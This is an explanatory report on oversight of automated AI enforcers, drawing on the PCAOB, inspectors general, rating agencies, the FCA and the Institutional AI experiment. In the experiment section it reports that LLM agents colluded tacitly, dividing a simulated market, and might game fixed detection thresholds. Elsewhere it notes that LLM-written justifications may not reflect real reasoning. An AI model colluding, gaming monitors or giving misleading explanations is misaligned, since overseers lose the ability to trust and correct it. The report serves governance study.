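# How to hold automated AI enforcement systems to account

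## What an automated enforcer is and how enforcers have been overseen

An automated enforcer is an AI system that detects breaches of rules, decides on them and imposes penalties, with little or no human involvement in each case. In a hypothetical payments network, AI agents buy and sell for the people and firms that own them, and the network's operator runs a system that scans the traffic and suspends any agent it classifies as breaking the rules. A suspended agent cannot pay its owner's suppliers or collect what customers owe. This is the intended penalty for breaking the rules, but if the classification is wrong, a business stops trading over something its agent never did, possibly without anyone having looked at the case.

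Anyone who can suspend, fine or block others holds power over them and needs a check. The body that does the checking also holds power and needs a check, since it could order the operator to switch off a system that works well, or overlook bad suspensions because the operator funds it. Governments have faced this problem with human enforcers for decades, and three cases have long records: the regulator of US company auditors, the inspectors general inside US federal agencies, and the credit rating agencies with their supervisors.

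### Detecting, deciding, penalising

Enforcement consists of three acts: detecting conduct that may breach a rule, deciding whether it did and what should follow, and penalising, which means putting a consequence such as a fine, suspension or block into effect. An operator can automate any of these without the others. A system that only detects gives an employee a list of possible breaches to review. If the system also decides, and a second program freezes accounts based on its decisions, the two programs together automate enforcement, although neither does all three acts. Someone who examines each program separately could miss this. Identifying an automated enforcer therefore means checking whether a person can stop the process between detection and penalty.

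Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make much the same distinction. An AI that only analyses and presents information does not change who is responsible, because a human makes the final decision. An AI is fully autonomous when it both makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's recommendations may at some point start rubber-stamping them instead of judging for themselves.

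An official's signature is therefore weak evidence that a system only advises. A better test is whether the reviewer meets the conditions that Reed and colleagues set for meaningful oversight. The reviewer must be able to see what the system is doing, understand it, and have both the authority and the practical capacity to intervene. If an employee of the payments network gets a one-line alert for each suspension, has a few seconds to approve it and has never refused one, the system holds the power, whatever the employee's job description. If the employee sees the underlying transactions, has time to read them and regularly rejects recommendations, the system advises. Many real arrangements will fall between these cases, and it seems safer to treat those systems as enforcers until the operator can produce a record of refusals.

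None of this moves responsibility from people to machines. The Dutch tax authority once argued that no human had personally made the discriminatory decisions that followed from its automated fraud scores. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output has regulatory responsibility for doing so.

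In practice, the responsible party may not know enough. An AI system usually reaches its user through a chain of companies. A developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it to a purpose, and the user runs it. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how anyone will use it, and the user may never hear of those failure modes. On the payments network, these could easily be three separate firms. An overseer with authority over only the operator might trace a run of wrong suspensions to a company it has no right to inspect.

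### The chain of four

In this report, the regulated party is the person, company or AI agent that the enforcer can penalise. The overseer is the body that checks the enforcer, and the reviewing body checks the overseer. The payments network has a regulated party and an enforcer, but a designer has to supply the overseer and the reviewing body.

The table places the three older cases on the same chain. In it, the PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of US public companies. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, and ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority. The Integrity Committee belongs to the council that all federal inspectors general share.

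| Case | Regulated party | Enforcer | Overseer | Reviewing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Public companies | Audit firms | PCAOB | SEC |
| Federal agencies | Agencies and their staff | Inspectors general | Integrity Committee | Congress and GAO |
| Credit ratings | Borrowers | Rating agencies | SEC in the US, ESMA in the EU | Congress and GAO for the SEC; the EU's political institutions for ESMA |

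One body can play two of these roles. To an audit firm, the PCAOB is an enforcer, because it finds faults, rules on them and issues fines. The table lists it as an overseer because audit firms themselves police companies' accounts. Its record can therefore help someone designing a check on an AI system decide both how to inspect an enforcer and how to restrain one. The chain of oversight has to stop somewhere, and where it should stop is a separate problem.

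### Auditors and the PCAOB

An audit firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them, or states that it cannot give one. Around the turn of the century, accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies cost investors billions of dollars and shook confidence in the securities markets (Saylor Academy, *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). The U.S. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation outside the government with five full-time members. The Board registers and disciplines audit firms and writes auditing standards. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and other firms at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*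 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes this duty to publish as unique among US regulators with inspection powers. For each violation, the Board can fine a person up to $100,000 and a firm up to $2 million. These limits rise to $750,000 and $15 million for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct and for repeated negligence. The Board can suspend a firm or revoke its registration as a disciplinary penalty for a violation only in these more serious cases.

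The SEC must approve the Board's rules and budget before they take effect. It can increase, reduce or cancel any sanction the Board imposes, and it can by rule relieve the Board of responsibility for enforcing any given part of the law. It also controls the Board's membership and money, and it used that control in 2025 and 2026 to replace nearly the whole Board and shrink its budget. This is the strongest link between an overseer and a reviewing body in the table. It lets the SEC correct a bad decision in an individual case, where a weaker reviewer could only complain about it.

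### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an official inside a federal agency who audits and investigates that agency. Agencies sometimes had internal audit units before, but these could answer to the managers whose programmes they examined. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) dates the modern office to the late 1950s and its spread to the 1970s, when congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in the department's own auditors. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976 and extended the model to 12 agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. A Senate committee said the aim was to end the conflict of interest in putting auditors under the person they audit. There are now 70 inspectors general. They can read their agency's records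 directly, subpoena documents, take testimony under oath, hire their own staff and receive complaints from employees whose identity they protect. The head of the agency cannot stop an audit, except in some cases that involve national security.

Inspectors general produce reports. Twice a year, most of them send one to the agency head, who must forward it to Congress unaltered but may add comments. If a report concerns a particularly serious problem, the agency head must forward it within seven days. An investigation can lead to a prosecution or a dismissal, but a prosecutor or a manager must take that step, and the agency may leave recommendations unimplemented.

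Oversight of inspectors general themselves works in a similar way. Congress set up the council of inspectors general in 2008, with an Integrity Committee to look into alleged wrongdoing by inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) describes a committee made up mostly of inspectors general, plus one representative each from the Office of Government Ethics and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. When the committee accepts a complaint, another inspector general's office investigates it. The committee then sends findings and recommendations to whoever appointed the accused official. That person, the President or an agency head, decides what to do and can also remove inspectors general for other reasons, as the President did with 18 of them in early 2025.

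### Rating agencies

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, or how safe a particular security is. They are private firms whose ratings began as opinions, but lawmakers and regulators then wrote those ratings into rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*, ratings from agencies with a certain SEC designation carried significant weight in federal and state legislation, financial regulators' rules and private contracts, although no federal statute or regulation defined the designation at the time. The SEC's staff granted it by letter until 2006, according to the SEC's *Learn More About NRSROs* (2016).

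By then the agencies had many critics. The U.S. Senate (2006) recorded complaints about conflicts of interest, ratings that lagged well behind the markets, and anticompetitive conduct. That September, the U.S. Congress passed the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*, whose stated aim was to improve ratings through accountability, transparency and competition. It introduced formal registration and gave the SEC authority to oversee the agencies that register. After many ratings failed in the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added fines, reports on internal controls and published performance statistics. It also ordered every federal agency to remove references to ratings from its own rules, according to the SEC's page *Credit Rating Agencies*. Congress was trying both to supervise the agencies more closely and to make their ratings matter less in law. The second effort has only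 partly succeeded. In their annual review of the industry, SEC (2025) staff reported that insurance companies still commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against an investment.

SEC staff examine each registered agency at least once a year. There were ten at the end of 2024, and three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. The examiners check, among other things, whether an agency follows its own methods, manages its conflicts of interest and handles complaints. They are not allowed to regulate the ratings or the methods behind them, and the SEC staff warn that registration is no "seal of approval". Under a similar limit, an overseer of the payments network could confirm that the operator had followed its written procedure for every suspension, but could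 not ask whether the suspended agents had broken any rule. A designer could create this serious gap without noticing, by giving the overseer access to procedures and logs but no authority to question results.

The SEC is itself subject to oversight. Its staff submit an annual report on the rating agencies to a committee in each house of Congress, and GAO (March 2026) has examined the controls the SEC applies to its own staff, including staff in its Office of Credit Ratings.

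Europe gave its supervisor stronger powers. The European Parliament's *Credit rating agencies* (2011) summarises the regulation that made ESMA the only supervisor of rating agencies in the EU. ESMA can inspect an agency's premises without warning, fine it up to 20% of its annual turnover, suspend the use of its ratings for regulatory purposes and, as a last resort, withdraw its registration. Withdrawal is a serious threat because it removes much of the reason to buy an agency's ratings. *Ratings Agencies*, by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains that banks, insurers and other supervised firms may use only authorised agencies' ratings for regulatory purposes.

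### How far the comparison holds

None of these is a close match for an automated enforcer. Inspectors general detect wrongdoing and reach conclusions, but they mostly cannot punish. Their record is therefore a good source of lessons about access to information and independence from the body under audit, but offers very little on how to restrain a penalty. Rating agencies are even less similar, because a borrower with a poor rating has broken no rule, and any more expensive credit or higher capital charge for a buyer results from how other people react to the rating. They are relevant because of how their opinions became binding. The same could happen to the payments network's suspensions if banks or rival networks started turning away any agent on its list, which would give the system a power that nobody had decided to give it.

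The PCAOB comes nearest, since it performs all three acts itself. It performs them slowly, though. Before it disciplines a firm it must bring specific charges, hear the firm's defence and write a statement that justifies the sanction. An automated enforcer differs from all these human bodies in ways that change what a check has to do:

- It can go from detection to penalty before a person could open the file, so an overseer who arrives afterwards finds the harm already done.
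- It can decide more cases in a day than any staff could read in a year, whereas the PCAOB publishes a little over 150 inspection reports annually.
- Identical copies of one model make the identical mistake wherever the same kind of case turns up, and they make it at the same time.
- The operator can alter every copy at once, in an afternoon, which makes errors quick to fix and also means that last month's inspection may describe a system no longer in use.

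Reed and colleagues go further on the third of these. They expect that agents from different firms will converge on similar behaviour if they share training data and similar underlying models, even without colluding, and that reliance on a few model and cloud providers will create single points of failure. They also write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, which can't be right, because inspectors who learned from the same manual will overlook the same things without agreeing to. Still, inspectors have different backgrounds, while copies of a model share the same one, so a second automated checker from the same provider may add much less protection than a second inspector would.

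Written reasons also lose some of their value when an AI system writes them. The PCAOB must justify each sanction, which gives the firm something to contest and the SEC something to review. A system built on a large language model could easily attach a fluent justification to every suspension, but Reed and colleagues caution that such an explanation need not reflect how the system actually reached its decision.

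## Listing what the automated enforcer can do

A check can only restrain powers that its designer knows about. Those powers may be spread over several programs and contracts, so the first task is to list them in one place. Seven questions cover most of what a designer needs:

- What does the system see? An enforcer that reads only payments can't weigh anything in a party's favour that the payments don't show, such as an owner's instruction to the agent.
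- What may it decide alone? This includes every decision that a person approves without the time or information to refuse it.
- Which penalties can it impose? The list should include penalties that the operator has built in but never used.
- How fast do they take effect? The gap between decision and effect is the only time in which anyone can prevent a mistake.
- Can anyone undo them? The payments network can restore a suspended agent's access in a moment, but its owner won't get back the orders lost that morning.
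- Who can change the rules? Besides the written rules, this covers the thresholds, the underlying model and the instructions that the model receives.
- Who relies on the verdicts? Anyone else who acts on them, such as a bank, makes the penalty heavier.

### The governance graph

A proposal from January 2026 would put many of the answers into a public file. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone can't keep AI agents within the rules, partly because agents that behave well separately may start colluding once they interact. They propose placing the agents within an institution described in a "governance graph", which defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review evidence.

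Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a working version with three main parts, described in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. One part is the manifest, a machine-readable file that is published before the agents start and cannot be changed while they run. It lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended, or briefly "credited" on the way back), the permitted moves between them, and the size of each fine. A digital fingerprint lets anyone confirm which version is in force.

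The Oracle reads public market figures, opens a case when they cross fixed thresholds, and judges it. Its four signals are firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying too similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A decision procedure written into the manifest then picks a response based on the case and the firm's current state. The Controller checks that the manifest permits this response, imposes the penalty, and records it in a log that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

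The Oracle does arithmetic on public data and uses no language model. Strictly speaking, it is an ordinary program, and only the firms it polices are AI agents. This makes its decisions much easier to audit, because someone with the manifest, the matching software and the market figures can rerun them. If the payments network uses a trained model to classify transactions, an overseer could not rerun its decisions from a published rulebook alone.

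### What enforcement did in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by an AI model, could make the same two products. Each round they chose quantities, up to a limit on total output. Their prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit and up to 30 rounds of market history. They could keep notes for themselves but could not talk to each other. Earlier work by other researchers had found that agents in such a market often divide it without being told to, each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival.

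The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt contained a fixed ban on collusion and market division. In the third, the governance graph was running, and every round each firm read a notice with its status, the conduct being monitored, any penalties and how to return to good standing. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models that newer ones have since overtaken, in all six pairings. Each pairing ran 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs in each.

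They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing concentration and specialisation with the levels expected if each firm made its best response to the other. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times the expected level.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
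| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall. When two GPT-5 Mini agents played each other, the mean score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

Over the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted at least once in 81 runs. The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. So the threat of penalties alone did not deter most firms, and much of the effect presumably came from firms changing their behavior after a warning or a fine.

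The fall in collusion is large and consistent, but its cause and meaning are less certain. The Oracle penalises concentration and specialisation, and the final score is calculated from the same two measures. A firm that learned to keep those figures low would score well even if it had found some other way to hold output down. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by about 16%, which fits with weaker collusion, but the fines would also have reduced them.

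Firms under the graph also received notices with new feedback every round, including advice to diversify, while firms under the ban kept reading the same text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false positives, but their results don't show how many of the 427 fines hit a firm that was not colluding, which is the first figure an overseer would want.

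The inventory also shows a gap in the penalties. Under the manifest, warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the rate of a fine. These provisions help firms that have improved their conduct or whose penalties have run out. None of them corrects a penalty the Oracle imposed by mistake, for which a firm would need its money back and some form of appeal.

### When a penalty deters

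The theory behind the graph is a short calculation. Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain *G*, the enforcer catches the breach with probability *p*, and a party it catches loses *S* but keeps the gain. The breach is then worth *G* − *pS* on average, which is a loss if *pS* is greater than *G*. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the same condition for collusion, where *G* is the extra profit per round over honest competition and *S* is the fines plus the expected loss from suspension.

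To deter a violation that gains someone 100, the penalty must exceed 100 ÷ 0.95, or about 105, if the chance of detection is 95%. If the chance is 20%, it must exceed 500. An enforcer that catches few violators can therefore still deter violations, but it needs much heavier penalties than one that catches nearly everyone.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because an honest party also risks the penalty and so gains less by staying honest. If the enforcer penalises honest conduct with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*S* > *G*. A false alarm rate of 0.5% raises the required penalty only from about 105 to about 106, but a rate of 50% would raise it to about 222.

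The condition assumes a party that calculates and wants profit. An agent that breaks a rule because of a software fault makes no such calculation, so a heavier penalty will change its behaviour only if its owner responds by fixing the fault. *S* must also be the party's actual loss. On the payments network, an owner might abandon a suspended agent and register a new one, which would reduce the penalty to the cost of registering plus the trade lost in between. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on collusion among AI agents, list such identity changes as an open problem.

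Whoever sets *p* and *S* holds the power, whatever the written rules are. Suppose a public authority writes the payments network's rules and fixes the penalty *S* at 106, while the operator's engineers choose the detection threshold. If they raise it until the system catches only 20% of breaches (*p* = 0.2), an offender who gains 100 from a breach pays an average penalty of about 21 and keeps about 79. The engineers would have nearly repealed the rule without changing its text. They could have an innocent reason, such as many complaints about false alarms, so the inventory should name the person who can move the threshold as well as the person who writes the rule.

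### Guardian agents

Some companies sell "guardian agents", AI agents that watch other AI agents and block actions that they classify as unsafe or forbidden. The paper on the Cournot experiment draws on an older distinction between constraining which acts are possible and penalising acts afterwards. Guardian agents mostly constrain which acts are possible, whereas the graph in the experiment penalises acts afterwards, since firms remain free to choose any quantity within their limits.

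Blocking changes the deterrence calculation because a blocked breach brings the agent neither gain nor loss. An attempt is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*G*, which stays above zero unless the guardian catches everything. At 95% detection (*p*) and a gain (*G*) of 100, each attempt is still worth 5. An agent that can keep trying without penalty, with the same chance each time, will get through after 20 attempts on average. To make attempts unprofitable, the operator has to add a penalty for each blocked attempt, which must exceed about 5 at 95% detection and 400 at 20%. The guardian then punishes as well as blocks, even though the change may look like a minor software setting.

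A block can do harm even without a further penalty. If a guardian stops a payment an hour before a deadline, allowing it the next day is no remedy. Because a block looks milder than a fine, an operator may leave it off the list of penalties, and then nobody would count the mistaken blocks.

How much outside checking a guardian needs depends largely on whose agents it can stop. A firm that runs one over its own agents suffers much of the harm from a wrong block and can switch the guardian off. When a platform imposes one on its customers' agents, that harm falls on people who may have had no say in the choice. The platform's guardian is an automated enforcer like the one on the payments network, and the list of those who can change the rules should include its developer, because a model update can change what it blocks.

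Some blocks don't require a judgement of this kind. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) reports that payments firms are developing spending controls for AI agents, along with records that identify the agent, the owner's consent and the transaction. An owner can predict what a spending cap will stop by reading it. A guardian that judges each payment in context can catch frauds that stay under the cap, but nobody can look up its limits on a settings page.

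### The FCA's agentic supervisory model

Sheldon Mills wrote that report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. The FCA's board had asked Mills, then one of its executive directors, how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. One of the report's seven priority recommendations, published in July 2026, is that the FCA should consider building an "agentic supervisory model". Firms increasingly share AI models, cloud platforms and data sources. When a widely used model changes its behaviour, each firm may notice only a faint signal, but a regulator that watches all of them could see the pattern.

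Mills describes five levels of autonomy, named after the person's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works with it as a partner. A consultant decides after the AI compares options and makes a recommendation. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Only an observer-level system would be an automated enforcer, and Mills recommends that the FCA develop AI "to the Consultant and Approver levels, not Observer".

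The model would cover all of the FCA's work. It would speed up the processing of applications for authorisation, which firms need to do regulated business. In supervision, AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, prepare requests for information, log open issues, and watch complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time. To support enforcement, surveillance tools would search transactions and order books for signs of market abuse. People would still decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action.

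Two passages leave room for more automation than this division suggests. Mills proposes that the FCA automate "routine, lower-risk processes", so someone must decide what counts as routine. Mills also keeps engagement with firms among the human tasks, except for communication between agents. An FCA agent might then question a firm's agent without a supervisor reading the exchange. Even without a penalty, answering costs the firm money, and the answer may start a case. Mills does not settle how far such exchanges should go and suggests that the FCA might have to approach them case by case.

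Mills warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation and reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA considers how to set its tolerances. Better surveillance raises *p* in the deterrence condition, so a penalty that was proportionate when the FCA caught few breaches may be far too heavy once it catches most of them.

The FCA has since moved towards the idea in stages. In July its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review in an FCA statement but did not commit the regulator to any particular recommendation. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* goes further, reporting that the FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work and intervenes sooner. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, a draft speech by chief executive Nikhil Rathi for 22 October 2026 envisaged AI agents helping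 staff to review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists still made the difficult judgements. That seems close to what Mills proposed, although it does not settle who will make the easy ones. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms, which are separate from how the FCA uses AI itself.

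### The payments network in numbers

The table compares the payments network with the two systems whose designs are public. It shows that the network gives its operator more unchecked power than either of the other two does.

| Question | Governance graph | Proposed FCA model | Payments network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it see? | Public output, prices and market shares | Firms' submissions, trading data, complaints and prices | All transactions on the network |
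| What may it decide alone? | Every case and penalty | Routine, lower-risk processes | Every suspension |
| Which penalties? | Warning, fine, temporary suspension | None without a person's decision | Suspension |
| How fast? | Within the round | After a person approves | At once |
| Can anyone undo them? | They expire or shrink; no refund for mistakes | A person can refuse beforehand | Access returns, lost trade does not |
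| Who changes the rules? | The manifest's author, between runs | The FCA | The operator |
| Who relies on the verdicts? | Both firms, which see each other's status | FCA supervisors | Owners, and perhaps banks |

How often the payments network imposes a wrongful suspension depends on how common breaches are and how accurately the system detects them. Suppose the network carries 10 million agent transactions a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are breaches. Suppose also that the system catches 95% of breaches and falsely flags 0.5% of honest transactions. For simplicity, each flagged transaction leads to one suspension.

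Suppose an automated enforcer checks 10 million transactions, of which 10,000 are breaches. If it catches 95% of the breaches, it makes 9,500 correct suspensions and misses 500 breaches. If it also imposes suspensions for 0.5% of the 9,990,000 honest transactions, it makes 49,950 wrong suspensions. Only about 16% of its 59,450 suspensions are correct, because honest transactions outnumber breaches by almost a thousand to one.

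The outcome depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Wrong suspensions a day | Correct suspensions a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 9,500 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 49,950 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 4,995 | 9,500 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 9,500 | 90% |

Even if the system caught all 10,000 breaches, the share of correct suspensions would rise only from 16% to 17% at the original false alarm rate. Regulated parties therefore learn almost nothing about their risk of being wrongly suspended from an operator's advertised detection rate.

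Successful deterrence lowers the share of suspensions that are correct. Suppose the penalties stop nine out of ten breaches, leaving 1,000 a day. The same software catches 950 of them and still wrongly suspends 49,995 agents, so fewer than 2% of its suspensions are correct. A false alarm rate that the operator could defend when breaches were common may become indefensible once they are rare.

Having a person review each case before enforcement, as Mills recommends for the FCA, would be expensive at this scale. If each of the 59,450 daily cases takes five minutes, the network needs nearly 5,000 hours of review a day, or about 620 people working eight-hour shifts. With only 20 reviewers, each case would get about ten seconds, and enforcement would still be automated in practice. A second AI could sort the cases first, but it would help only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the original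 system's.

The operator could instead demand stronger evidence before suspending anyone, which would usually reduce both false alarms and detection. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alarms to 0.01%, but the system then catches only 20% of breaches. It now makes 2,000 correct suspensions and 999 wrong ones, so about two thirds are right. However, to deter a breach with a gain of 100, the penalty must now exceed 500 instead of about 105. The combined loss to honest owners falls from roughly 5.3 million a day to 0.5 million, but each owner of a wrongly suspended agent loses almost five times as much.

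Someone has to choose between many small injustices and a few large ones. A small business that could absorb a loss of 105 might not survive one of 500, but the network as a whole might well prefer the stricter threshold. If the inventory leaves out the threshold and the size of the penalty, the operator's engineers will make that choice, perhaps without realising it.

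## Choosing who can appoint, remove and fund the overseer

On the payments network, the overseer should be the first outsider to notice 49,950 wrong suspensions a day and to publish the figure. The operator won't enjoy reading it. Whether the head of the overseer publishes it anyway depends partly on who chose that person, who can dismiss them, and who sets next year's budget. A designer has five main instruments:

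- Removal at will lets whoever holds the power dismiss the overseer's head at any time, for any reason or none.
- Removal for cause allows dismissal only on grounds fixed in advance. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Someone has to judge whether the grounds exist, and the protection is only as good as that judge.
- A fixed term sets the date on which the job ends. It doesn't prevent an earlier dismissal, and a head who wants a second term may spend the last year of the first one pleasing whoever grants it.
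- Shared appointment makes two bodies agree on the choice, as when the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It keeps out some loyalists, but the post stays empty while the two disagree.
- A protected budget is money that the body under scrutiny can't cut or hold back. Without it, a hostile paymaster has no need to dismiss anyone.

Real institutions mix these arrangements. PCAOB members have five-year terms, but the SEC can remove them at will and must approve their budget. Inspectors general in the large departments need Senate confirmation but have no fixed term.

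### The argument over removal

American judges have argued over these choices for a century, and the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) set out both sides at length. The President had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, without citing any of the grounds for removal in its statute. The Court sided with the President by six votes to three.

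Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that officials who coerce others must answer to someone whom voters can remove. When FTC commissioners treat a company unjustly, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" only if the President can dismiss them. Roberts also doubted that job protection keeps politics out, because an agency that the President can't control tends to follow Congress instead. He cited a 2001 article to that effect by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

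Justice Neil Gorsuch added the history of William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whom President Roosevelt dismissed in 1933. The Court ruled the dismissal unlawful in 1935, in the precedent that *Slaughter* overturned. Humphrey got the job after a failed run for the Senate, apparently through party loyalty and perhaps through close links to timber firms that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. A rule against removal protects an overseer appointed for such reasons as much as it protects an honest one.

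Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent starts from the 1935 decision's point that nobody can rely on officials to defy someone who can fire them at will. Sotomayor warned that an agency under full presidential control could punish opponents and favour allies, and that other safeguards fail once officials lose their protection from removal. By law, no more than three of the five FTC commissioners may come from one party, and they generally serve seven-year terms. The President got round both rules by dismissing the two Democrats, and the FTC had two members left when the Court ruled.

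Both sides cite James Madison's 1789 remarks on the Comptroller of the Treasury, an official whose work partly resembled a judge's, for support. Sotomayor quotes Madison's remark that there may be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the executive's pleasure. Roberts replies that Madison actually proposed a term of years that the President could cut short.

Roberts's argument depends on voters knowing how officials have used their power, and an overseer's reports are one of the main ways they find out. Voters can hold a president to account at the next election for dismissing an overzealous commissioner, but a president who dismisses an auditor before the audit is published may never have to answer for its findings. The case for political control therefore seems strongest for an overseer that gives orders to the public and weakest for one that reports on its own superior. Inspectors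 general do almost nothing but report on their superiors, so their recent history is a fairly direct test of this.

### Inspectors general

The President may remove an inspector general without cause. The law only requires the President to tell Congress 30 days beforehand and to give the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Congress began requiring detailed reasons in 2022, after President Trump had removed inspectors general in his first term and cited only a "loss of confidence", as Law & Crime recounts. The delay gives Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish or hand over open work.

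On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to Government Executive (2025); other counts are slightly higher. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Congress got no notice. Senators asked for the reasons for the dismissals but still had no reply eight months later, CBS News reported.

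The government gave "changing priorities" as its reason for the dismissals. It also argued more broadly, to justify dismissals from independent commissions, that limits on removal unconstitutionally restrain the President's authority over the executive branch. A defender of the dismissals could add that a president should be able to choose who examines the administration's programmes, as a company's new owners might choose new auditors. But unlike a company's owners, who don't run it day to day, the President directs the departments that inspectors general examine.

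Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement requires irreparable harm, and Reyes concluded that they had not suffered it because the President could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. She left other remedies open and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. On 20 July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals, she told both sides how to prepare requests for a ruling without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the docket up to that date shows no appeal and no remedy.

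If the head of the payments network's overseer earns 300,000 a year and has four years left to serve, dismissal costs that person 1.2 million in pay. A notice rule that courts enforce only with money would restore 30 days' pay, about 25,000, or 2% of the loss. The rule is useful mainly because it requires reasons for the dismissal, which could embarrass whoever gives them. In 2025 the government avoided that embarrassment by not giving any reasons.

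Withholding money is another way to apply pressure. In autumn 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that releases funds approved by Congress, held back money for the council of inspectors general. A spokesperson said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. The office later agreed to continue the funding after senators asked it to. Even if the accusation had been fair, holding back the money was an odd response, because the council houses the Integrity Committee, which handles such complaints.

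Appointments matter at least as much over time. Cheryl Mason worked on the President's transition team and then as a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before the President nominated her as that department's inspector general. The Senate confirmed her in 2025, and in 2026 she was the only candidate to chair the council. Requiring Senate confirmation did not stop a department head's adviser from becoming that department's inspector general, presumably because the President's party controlled the Senate.

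### What happened to the work

In *Oversight diminished* (August 2026), the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, compares how many reports inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued in the first half of fiscal year 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. On average, they issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. The education department's inspector general issued 66% fewer audit reports, while those in two other departments issued more. By the end of May, the inspectors general's offices had 19% fewer staff on average than in December 2024.

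The deepest staff cuts and the steepest falls in investigative reports came in the same three offices. Treasury's office lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer investigative reports. The figures were 28% and 54% at Education, and 25% and 59% at Housing and Urban Development. The Partnership for Public Service suggests that investigations are the first work the offices cut because they are mostly optional.

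Cutting an overseer's budget can cut its discretionary investigations by a much larger proportion, because it must still staff its compulsory work. If compulsory work needs a share *m* of the original staff and the office loses a share *c* of all staff, its discretionary work falls by *c* ÷ (1 − *m*). With half the staff on compulsory work, a 25% cut in staff halves the discretionary work. Discretionary investigations are also the ones most likely to surprise the body under scrutiny.

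These counts can't show what the missing reports would have found. They give a review of a single facility the same weight as an audit of a national programme. The Partnership acknowledges this, but sees little reason to think that the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. The counts also can't separate the effect of the dismissals from that of staff cuts across the government or of the federal shutdown. The shutdown alone could explain some of the fall, since it lasted 43 days, nearly a quarter of the half-year.

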